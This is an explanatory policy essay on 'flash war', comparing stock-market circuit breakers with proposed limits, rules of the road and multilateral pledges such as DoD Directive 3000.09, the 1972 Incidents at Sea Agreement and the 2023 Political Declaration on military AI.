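# Safeguards Against Flash War: Circuit Breakers, Rules of the Road and Pledges of Human Control

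## How a flash war could start, and how a circuit breaker might stop it

A flash war is a conflict that automated military systems start or escalate faster than people can step in. The name comes from stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms reacting to one another make prices collapse within minutes. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew the comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He pointed out that exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have none. No war has yet been recorded as starting this way, so the worry rests on the likeness to markets and on reasoning about how armed machines would react to one another.

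Armed forces hand decisions to machines because the faster side has an advantage, and when one side gets faster, the other is under pressure to keep up. Some Chinese military scholars call the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors fielded machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Michael Horowitz and Scharre take up that question in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They argue that a government might remove people from the loop against its own wishes to keep pace, and that the same pressure applies to software that only advises commanders. The push towards autonomy continues. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*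 (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reported on preparations for a new US command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Horowitz and Scharre propose studying confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unintended war without limiting the weapons a state may own. These measures are of four kinds. States can share information and keep channels open, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the hotline they agreed in 1963; admit inspectors and observers; agree on rules of the road for how their forces behave when they meet; or limit the readiness or operations of those forces. The CNAS report ranges from general measures, such as talks between militaries, to narrow ones for autonomous vehicles and nuclear weapons. It gives the drawbacks of each and advocates none of them. The stock-market comparison most directly suggests a circuit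 breaker for weapons, which would be a limit on operations.

### Two machines, each working as designed

A flash war could start without any malfunction. Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* illustrates this with a textbook on insect genetics. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were pricing it with programs that worked exactly as their owners had set them to, yet the price rose to roughly $23.6 million. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other always charged 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round raised the price by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a book starting at, say, $40 would pass $23.6 million in the 56th round.

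The military version in the same essay involves two countries whose network defences retaliate automatically. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure, and A's defences retaliate. The growing volume of attacks crosses preset red lines, which widens the retaliation to new networks and turns an act of espionage into a cyber war that no official on either side chose.

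Drones and robotic ships could get into a similar loop where rival forces already operate close together, such as in the South China Sea. A human officer can work with an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from the CNAS report. An autonomous system follows its programming, even in situations its programmers never anticipated. It could provoke the other side just by crossing a border. If it fired, the other side couldn't tell whether the enemy's leaders meant the shot as a signal or the software behaved unexpectedly. Leys's 2020 law journal note, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, cites Scharre's argument that countries normally wary of autonomous weapons are more likely to deploy them in a crisis, because doing so keeps their own soldiers out of danger.

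### The crash of 6 May 2010

That September, a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the flash crash almost second by second. At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their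 combined holdings.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

Nobody could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds, and regulators took months to explain it. The pause helped by interrupting the machines' reactions to each other, but it covered only one market. Individual shares kept falling for some minutes after the futures had begun to recover, and a few sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker then in force.

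Regulators then lowered the market-wide thresholds and added a rule for individual shares. The rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops.

| US rule | Trigger | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes (none from 3:25 p.m.) |
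| Whole market, level 2 | Down 13% | 15 minutes (none from 3:25 p.m.) |
| Whole market, level 3 | Down 20% | Rest of the day |
| Single share, large companies | Pinned for 15 seconds at a band 5% from the average | 5 minutes |
| Single share, most others | Same, with a 10% band | 5 minutes |

(The bands are wider for very cheap shares.)

The record since then is mixed. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not go on to fall 13 per cent on any of them. It is hard to say whether the halts deserve the credit, because nobody can rerun those days without them. China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker with a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and a full close at 7. The thresholds were so close that traders who saw the first had every reason to sell before the second, which shows how a badly placed threshold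 can speed up the rush it was meant to stop. On 7 January the market hit both within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme the same day.

### Putting the pause into a weapon

The simplest way to apply the idea to war is to require a person to approve further action. Defense One called this a "human circuit breaker" and modeled it on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a "highest-confidence" alert of five incoming American missiles. He rightly distrusted the new system that had produced the alert and did not pass the warning up. But Petrov had minutes to judge one alert, and a person facing machines that trade fire every couple of seconds would have more to judge and less time.

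Designers can instead build the limit into the mission. The system may fight for a set time, inside a set area or for a set number of engagements, and must then stop until somebody renews permission. This is much closer to what the Chicago exchange did, because the stop is automatic and human judgment comes afterwards. Commanders can also keep the ability to recall the system or shut it down. The 2023 Political Declaration, a multilateral pledge on military AI, covers this ability in a clause on deactivating systems that misbehave.

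American policy already requires a built-in limit. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

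That clause is a loose circuit breaker, because it leaves the commander to set the limits on time and distance. It also applies only to single engagements, so a swarm could keep an exchange going for as long as there were targets, even if each member finished its own engagements on time. Scharre (2023), who helped write the original directive, annotated the new text and found it stricter in one way and looser in another. It adds a geographic limit to the 2012 version's limit on time. But the 2012 version required the department to "ensure" these things, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre called a softer requirement.

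The wording of Directive 3000.09 may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden years (DefenseScoop, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2023 text is therefore a sound guide to American policy up to the summer of 2026, but may not be after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste in a letter, asking how the Pentagon would guard against friendly fire and warning that adversaries might deliberately set off incidents by manipulating systems fielded in a hurry.

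Congress has moved partly in the other direction. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law and require methods for intervention or termination, along with fail-safes that allow manual control. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would help in deciding where to set a threshold. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The testing office that would have to check all this faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

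### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two forces, A and B, each with 100 drones, meet over disputed water. All the figures here are made up. Each force fires one shot every two seconds, and half of the shots destroy an enemy drone. Commanders on both sides need five minutes to find out what is happening.

With no limit on firing, five minutes allows 150 rounds of fire, and each force loses 75 drones before anyone has made a decision. If each force is instead capped at ten shots, after which its drones hold fire until a commander renews permission, the shooting ends after 20 seconds with five drones lost on each side. The commanders then have the remaining four minutes and 40 seconds to think.

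If only A has the cap, A stops at 20 seconds and B carries on.

| Case | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on either side | 75 | 75 |
| Both sides capped | 5 | 5 |
| Only A capped | 75 | 5 |
| Only A capped, and A withdraws | 15 | 5 |

A's cap spares only B's drones, because A's own losses depend on B's fire. A commander who cares about relative strength will see that A does better without a cap whatever B does, and B's commander can reason the same way. Each side then ends up with 25 drones when it could have had 95. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Defense One found the same trap in its cyber example, where the first country to stop hacking back is left exposed to the other.

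If A's capped drones can shoot back whenever B shoots at them, as most commanders would want, the cap has no effect. B's fire keeps A's going, and each side loses 75 again. If A's drones instead turn for home when they reach the cap, and need 40 seconds to get out of range, B gets 20 more shots and A's losses come to 15. The losses from pausing alone therefore depend heavily on whether the paused force can leave.

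### War without a referee

A stock exchange can halt all traders at once, whether or not they want to stop, but nobody has that power over two opposing armies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, accepts this and proposes a treaty to get around it. States would agree on an "escalation metric" built from measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders would have a circuit breaker tied to the metric. If the metric rose too fast, offensive action on all sides would pause or scale back, while sensors kept running so that commanders could still see what was happening. The paper cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent.

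Chemical weapons inspections look like a weak precedent, because inspectors visit plants and stockpiles and can take days. This breaker would need the software of two enemies to agree within seconds on a measurement of a battle that each is trying to hide from the other. It would also be hard to verify. Horowitz and Scharre note in the CNAS report that outsiders cannot see how an autonomous system is programmed, so neither side could be sure that the other's breaker was still connected. They see more promise in rules about outward behaviour, which a rival can watch, and suggest an agreement of this kind on incidents between autonomous systems.

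Even a working breaker would invite abuse. The writers at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledge that under their own scheme, an aggressor could keep each move just below the threshold and still take what it wanted. They answer that the metric could register subtler forms of aggression and that defenders could keep a right to respond in proportion. The second answer runs into the same problem as A's drones above, since a right to shoot back keeps the escalation going. Their third answer, that a defender may have to accept a local defeat to avoid a larger war, is more convincing, but it is unclear whether a government would agree to that in advance in a treaty. The Chinese market example raises another concern, because an attacker who knows where the threshold lies has a reason to do as much as possible before reaching it.

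Self-imposed limits don't need a referee. The United States adopted Directive 3000.09 without asking any rival to do the same. It had selfish reasons to, since a weapon that keeps fighting beyond what its commander intended can hit friendly troops or start a war that Washington does not want. The invented example suggests where such limits are practical. A patrol that can break off loses little by stopping first, but a one-sided cap could be ruinous for a force that has to stay and guard a ship or an airfield. Commanders will therefore be least willing to set a cap where they have the most to defend.

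A recall order works only if the weapon receives it. Militaries want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can carry on when it loses contact with its controllers, but a vehicle out of contact cannot receive word of a ceasefire. The CNAS report compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of the peace treaty had not yet crossed the Atlantic. An onboard timer avoids the problem because it needs no link. Under the directive's clause, the only permitted option for a system that cannot reach its operator is also to end the engagement. But the timer's length is a guess made in advance, so it may run out hours after a ceasefire has been agreed. And if a weapon stops when it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio, so designers who fear jamming will be tempted to let it keep fighting.

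The remaining safeguard is the person who approves the response. In a scenario from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offers a commander several responses. With minutes to act and no time to verify the report, the commander will probably accept it, and human judgment becomes a procedural step. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same problem, known as automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own doubts. People can also make things worse by stepping in, as frightened investors did in 2010 when they sold as prices fell and deepened the crash.

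Some of this depends on whether the person's job is to stop the system or to restart it. Someone who has to stop it during an exchange measured in seconds will nearly always be too late, but if the system has already stopped and needs a person's approval to resume, that person has the five minutes that the drone commanders lacked. They may still trust the machine too much and renew permission out of habit, and they have only as much time to resist that habit as the enemy allows.

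## Rules of the road for autonomous military systems

Rules of the road aim to prevent exchanges that a circuit breaker could stop only after they had begun. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972 after a decade of dangerous harassment between their navies. Pilots flew low over rival ships, and captains deliberately bumped each other's vessels. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had repeatedly buzzed the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

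### What the 1972 agreement required

Ships operating near each other had to remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision", according to the text quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016). They could not hinder the other side's formations. A ship could follow and spy on another, but only from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering" it. Captains could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launch objects towards passing ships, or shine lights onto their bridges. Pilots had to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching ships, and could not perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects near them.

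The rest of the agreement dealt with communication. Ships in sight of each other used standard international signals, plus extra codes for messages such as "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". Each side gave notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. The two sides reported incidents through their naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies met every year to discuss them, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The agreement did not require either side to give up ships or weapons. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

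The Incidents at Sea agreement was separate from SALT I, the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms limits, although Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report describes it as part of SALT I. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* lists it as a separate agreement, number 7379 in the official series. A history by Moss, of the US Naval War College, for the U.S. Naval Institute counts it among nearly a dozen agreements signed at the Moscow summit, where the arms control accords overshadowed it. The CNAS report also dates the negotiations from 1967, but Washington first proposed talks in March 1968, and the two sides did not meet until October 1971. The separation from SALT I matters because the naval agreement never depended on the arms limits and has outlived them. American and Russian officers were still holding the annual review in Moscow in May 2021, according to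 the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### How much difference it made

Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who taught law at the Naval War College, gives the most specific count, with incidents falling from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the signing. He took the figures from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, and they depend heavily on what counts as an incident. According to a review by Bogart, the naval historian David Winkler's book on these confrontations, *Incidents at Sea*, lists only some 250 adversarial encounters, less than three years' worth at 100 a year.

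The fall in incidents could also have had other causes. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, without an agreement, and rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in an exercise. They write that the two governments came to terms because both feared that a collision might escalate, both were by then spying on each other in similar ways, and relations were generally improving. All three reasons would have encouraged restraint even without an agreement. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, is more sceptical, arguing that the agreement did not reduce the tension and only changed the form of the confrontation.

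The navies' use of the procedures provides better evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, as the commander of the Pacific Fleet recalls in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). That year the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He added that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

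The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of a series of violations against the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the review, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the right place to seek redress. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish socialising. These stories come from officers who had reason to speak well of their own agreement, but they describe specific behaviour that changed after a specific complaint, which the yearly totals cannot show.

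The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances in the 1972 agreement, but the Americans refused, so it relies on general standards like "well clear". An experienced captain can interpret such a standard, but a program needs a number, or a substitute that the other navy has never seen. Moss argues that the time may have come for fixed distances, since radar and GPS now make them easy to measure. He cites a Russian attack aircraft that flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots in February 2017. But if the distance were fixed, a hostile captain would also know exactly how close he is allowed to come.

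The other gap is encounters between submarines, which the agreement left out at American insistence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Submarines depend on hiding, as will many uncrewed underwater vehicles.

### The same idea for machines

Scharre sketched simple rules for robotic weapons in his book *Army of None* (2018). Under these rules, a robotic vehicle should fire only if fired upon, and its return fire should be limited and proportionate. His doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapons and Stability* (King's College London, 2020), examines the dangers that motivate such rules, especially what happens in a crisis when machines that lack judgment decide on the use of force.

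The CNAS report turned this into a proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. States would write down how their autonomous systems behave when they meet foreign forces. They would also share information about possible deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult on questions that came up, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would have to be in writing so that everyone knows what to expect, but it would not have to be legally binding.

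The main attraction of rules of the road is that a rival can check behaviour without seeing the code, since anyone with radar can tell whether a drone keeps its distance. But a rival can verify only past conduct. A drone that has behaved well in a hundred calm encounters may behave differently in the first tense one, and its owner can load new software overnight.

Horowitz and Scharre would therefore like rules that enforce themselves because breaking them hurts the breaker. In their examples from the laws of war, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death, and soldiers who fake a surrender teach the other side to ignore real ones. Driving on the right is similar, because a driver who switches sides is likely to crash. The comparison to driving holds only as long as both sides mainly want to avoid a crash.

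The second historical model, maritime prize law, failed to restrain submarines. It developed from the 12th century onwards to govern ships in wartime. Warships and privateers (private vessels with a government licence to attack enemy trade) spent long periods at sea beyond anyone's control, much as an autonomous vehicle might. The rules covered which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, how much force was allowed, what happened to cargo and how to keep crews safe. To follow these rules in the First World War, a submarine had to surface, where its target could sink it. Governments tried to regulate submarines early in the 20th century, but the reward for breaking the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. If an autonomous weapon worked best by striking first and unseen, its users would have the same incentive to break any rule that required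 it to announce itself and wait.

### Shooting second, markings and closed areas

The CNAS report suggests that a country could declare, without waiting for a treaty, that its autonomous vehicles will fire back if fired upon. If every country did so and also adopted a shoot-second posture, under which an autonomous system fires only after being fired upon, no machine working as intended would fire first.

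Waiting for the first hit before firing suits uncrewed systems better than crewed ones. A captain who waits risks sailors' lives, while the owner of a robotic boat risks only the boat. Under American rules of engagement, commanders must defend themselves against "demonstrated hostile intent" as well as hostile acts. Moss asks at what point a high-speed pass at deck level demonstrates such intent. This is hard for a human to judge and harder for a program, so there is a good case for not leaving the decision to the program. The posture makes less sense for a drone that guards something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier, because the first shot may hit the carrier instead of the drone. It also does nothing to end an exchange of fire, as the invented drone battle showed.

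A military vehicle could show foreign crews its degree of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast, much as a fighter pilot tips a wing to reveal the missiles underneath. Unlike the missiles, a light that means "autonomous" could be false, so states would need strong reasons to signal truthfully. Degrees of autonomy are also hard to define, and one vehicle may switch between several modes in a day. Even operators misread their own systems, which may have contributed to an American Patriot battery shooting down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

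Another risk is that a boat that signals it has no crew may invite rougher treatment. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019. Neither incident led to war, and it's at least plausible that the absence of a crew made it easier both to attack and to show restraint afterwards.

States could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes or waters that several countries claim. But the most dangerous places are those whose ownership is disputed, and a government that withdraws its drones from them may seem to be weakening its claim. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations, 1990) is a looser precedent. It provided for "Special Caution Areas", which stayed open to both sides but where they had to avoid harming each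 other's forces. It also banned harmful interference with command networks. For autonomous systems, that ban might be more useful than a closed zone, because a jammed vehicle cannot receive an order to return.

### An uncrewed boat meets a patrol ship

Suppose country A sends an armed, uncrewed boat to survey waters that country B also claims. A has announced the trip four days ahead. The boat broadcasts that it is steering itself and will not fire first, and both countries have agreed on a minimum distance of 500 metres. (The details here are invented.)

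B's patrol ship approaches from the boat's right. Under the ordinary collision regulations, the vessel with the other on its right gives way, so the boat turns and passes 700 metres behind the ship. Without needing to look at the boat's code, the patrol captain checks its position against the notice, sees that it followed the rules, and logs the meeting. If he thought it had strayed, he would call the hotline, and B could raise the matter again at the annual review.

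If the patrol ship mistakenly turns toward the boat from 500 metres away and the two vessels close at 15 metres a second, they collide in about 33 seconds, before anyone has found the right person on the hotline. Each side then has its own radar track and its own view of who should have given way. The shoot-second rule also leaves open whether a ramming counts as being fired upon, and the boat's software needs an answer. Counting it would let a steering error start a gunfight, while not counting it would let B ram the boat without drawing fire.

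A sensor error is worse because both sides can obey the rules and still fight. The patrol ship sends up a signal flare, the boat's sensors classify it as incoming fire, and the boat shoots back. The patrol crew sees an unprovoked attack and returns fire. Each side's log records that the other shot first. Even if such errors are rare, they add up over many encounters. If A has 50 boats, each boat has four encounters a day, and the software makes this mistake once in 10,000 encounters, A's fleet will wrongly open fire about once every 50 days.

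A deliberate provocation doesn't require an error. Because the boat always gives way to ships on its right, B's captain can keep approaching from that side and drive it out of the disputed area without breaking a rule. He can fire a shot across its bow and publish film of its response. Or he can stay in port and leave the provocation to fishing boats, which aren't bound by an agreement between navies.

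### What happened between later rivals

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea. The talks resembled the annual review under the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the new agreement lacked the earlier one's detailed rules. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* dismisses it as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". The Americans wanted to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese preferred to discuss broader political and military issues.

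On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Two of them, both civilian, tried to snag the sonar cable it was towing, then stopped in its path and forced it to make an emergency stop. Only one of the five vessels belonged to the Chinese navy, so an agreement between the two navies alone would not have covered the other four.

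More detailed rules might not have helped. Redden and Saunders conclude that the existing rules at sea were good enough, and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and threatening, while Washington regards it as routine. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more". Chinese harassment is meant to drive the Americans away by raising the risk of an accident, so a rule against dangerous manoeuvres does little to restrain it.

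Uncrewed vessels would change this calculation because a collision would put no American crew at risk. China might harass them less because threatening a collision would achieve much less, or more because causing one would be less risky.

In November 2014 the two defence departments adopted detailed rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters. That year both countries also joined a Pacific naval code for unplanned encounters. The code is voluntary, and a Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, said it would not affect conduct in the disputed East and South China Seas, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. Incidents continued, as the CNAS report acknowledges. There might have been more without the rules, but the rules did not settle the dispute over surveillance.

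The border between India and China offers a more encouraging case. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the disputed frontier in the Himalayas. The two countries reaffirmed their border measures in 2005. These agreements did not prevent a clash one night in June 2020 that killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, but the soldiers fought with clubs and stones. Horowitz and Scharre think the norm against firearms probably kept the death toll down. The norm weakened that September, with the first shots fired on the border in years.

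A ban on firing is narrow and easy to observe, and soldiers kept to it even while they were killing each other. A machine might keep to it more reliably than a frightened soldier, but it would not understand, as a soldier does, that a rule about rifles also covers other actions that could escalate a brawl.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 for the annual meeting under the 1998 agreement. They reviewed how both sides had carried out the 2014 rules over the past year, discussed ways to improve safety and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had held a working meeting in Hawaii in May.

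Neither that account, which draws on a Chinese navy statement, nor the defence ministry's version in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) mentions uncrewed systems. Both statements are short, so the officers may still have discussed them, or the two governments may think the 2014 rules already apply. The law doesn't help much, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew under military discipline, and lawyers still disagree about the legal status of uncrewed naval vessels.

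In February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called in the *New York Times* for new confidence-building measures between China and the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre took this as a sign of interest in at least some parts of the Chinese military. But it was one officer's article, and resistance has also come from the American side. In 2011, when asked about an incidents agreement with China, Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, replied that the international collision regulations were enough.

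Pedrozo agreed with Roughead, partly because he thought such a deal would flatter a Chinese navy that then had no aircraft carriers and now has three. Redden and Saunders expected in 2012 that China's view might change in 10 to 15 years, or about now, as its navy grew and operated farther from home. A navy that spies off other countries' coasts has more to gain from rules that protect spying ships, as the Soviets found.

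If the two governments do try, past experience suggests starting small. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements to give notice of missile launches and found that modest, clearly defined deals between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often failed because the parties' security interests differed too much. For uncrewed vessels, that points towards advance notice of deployments and a fixed minimum distance, both of which a patrol ship can check with its own radar.

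## The 2023 Political Declaration and other multilateral pledges

Multilateral pledges on military AI address how a military designs, tests and approves a system before using it. A patrol captain can track a drone's distance by radar but cannot tell from it how carefully the software was tested. The main pledge is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States proposed in February 2023 and revised that November. It has no legal force, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

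### How a promise without penalties could help

A military that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short, and so does a rival that suspects this. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. They think similar pressure may have hurried poison gas into use in the First World War. Each side would have less reason to rush if it believed the other was testing properly.

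Governments can start by publishing principles. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An official who wants to hold back an unready system can cite such principles to a commander who wants it now. Other governments can also take them as a sign that senior people know the risks. Both effects fade if a government plainly violates its own principles, and it may discredit the norm as well as itself.

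A code of conduct would commit several states to the same list. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague code could reduce momentum for a specific one, while a specific one could split the negotiators into rival forums, as has happened with rules for cyberspace. A state that gave up a capability because it trusted the code would also be vulnerable if another state cheated. They expect these incentives to favour informal codes that restrain very little, and what governments have since produced broadly fits that description.

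The CNAS report has more practical suggestions for test and evaluation, the checks a military runs to learn whether a system works safely and as intended. Leaders can publicly stress the importance of testing and, preferably, fund it. Militaries can publish how their testing process works without describing any particular weapon, much as the United States urges other countries to review the legality of new weapons but keeps its own reviews private. They can also agree on common standards, although nobody could enforce them.

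### What the Declaration covers

One of the final text's ten measures calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". In a commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023) point out that this measure does not extend to use. (Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the text.) A senior official could therefore approve an armed boat in peacetime and have no part in the decision to send it into a crisis two years later. Only the Declaration's measures on legal compliance, training and "appropriate care" would cover that decision.

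Under two other measures, every system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the military should test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. If the software keeps learning, somebody should monitor whether its safety features have degraded. A navy that followed both measures would not send software tested only on open-ocean surveys into a standoff over a reef. The training measure is meant to counter automation bias, the commander's weakness in the Suwałki Gap scenario.

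The last measure comes closest to a circuit breaker. States should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with AI that monitors the flight and destroys the vehicle if something goes wrong, faster than a person on the ground could. But "off course" is fairly easy to define for a rocket. In a flash war, every machine may be doing what its owner intended, as the two booksellers' programs were, so a monitor that checks one machine for misbehaviour would find none. Designers would have to treat the exchange between the machines as the unintended consequence, and give the monitor some way of measuring it.

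Testing has a similar limitation, because a navy can test its boat against its own ships but not against a rival's software. The Declaration says only that testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", which is vague. The invented fleet of 50 boats, with an error rate of one in 10,000 encounters, wrongly opened fire about once every 50 days. Cutting the rate to one in a million would lengthen the interval to nearly 14 years. But testers would need about three million encounters without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low. Only simulation could supply that many, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulated foreign crews were.

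The 2023 Political Declaration has no verification mechanism. Designs and data should be open to audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that the auditors are a state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides for itself what is appropriate. The declaration sets no limit on how fast a system may respond and no rule for encounters between two countries' systems. But the endorsers agreed to keep talking and to add measures, so they could have filled some of these gaps later.

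### The nuclear clause that disappeared

The February version of the declaration still had no announced endorsers when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) appeared in the *American Journal of International Law* that October. One of its twelve measures called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November text does not mention nuclear weapons.

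Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the removal of the nuclear clause to the countries Washington was trying to recruit. Many of them have no nuclear weapons, and they felt that agreeing to constrain such weapons would help to legitimise them. The removal did not change American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the same commitment. Most of the other edits were small, and some, such as the new reference to automation bias, strengthened the text. Depp also writes that the revision dropped the promise of continued discussions, but the final text includes it.

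### Who signed, and what they did

On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Within weeks 45 countries had joined the United States, and by March 2024 the total was 54. A few more may have signed after that.

China did not endorse the Declaration, although some accounts list it as an endorser. In November 2023, the South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent". The confusion probably comes from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States unveiled the Declaration there, and China endorsed the summit's separate "call to action", a looser text in which endorsers promised more dialogue and invited states to write national policies.

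Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were missing too, according to The Blaze, and Depp adds Pakistan. The Declaration therefore did not cover both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, or of India's rivalries with China and Pakistan. These rivalries are among those where a flash war seems most plausible.

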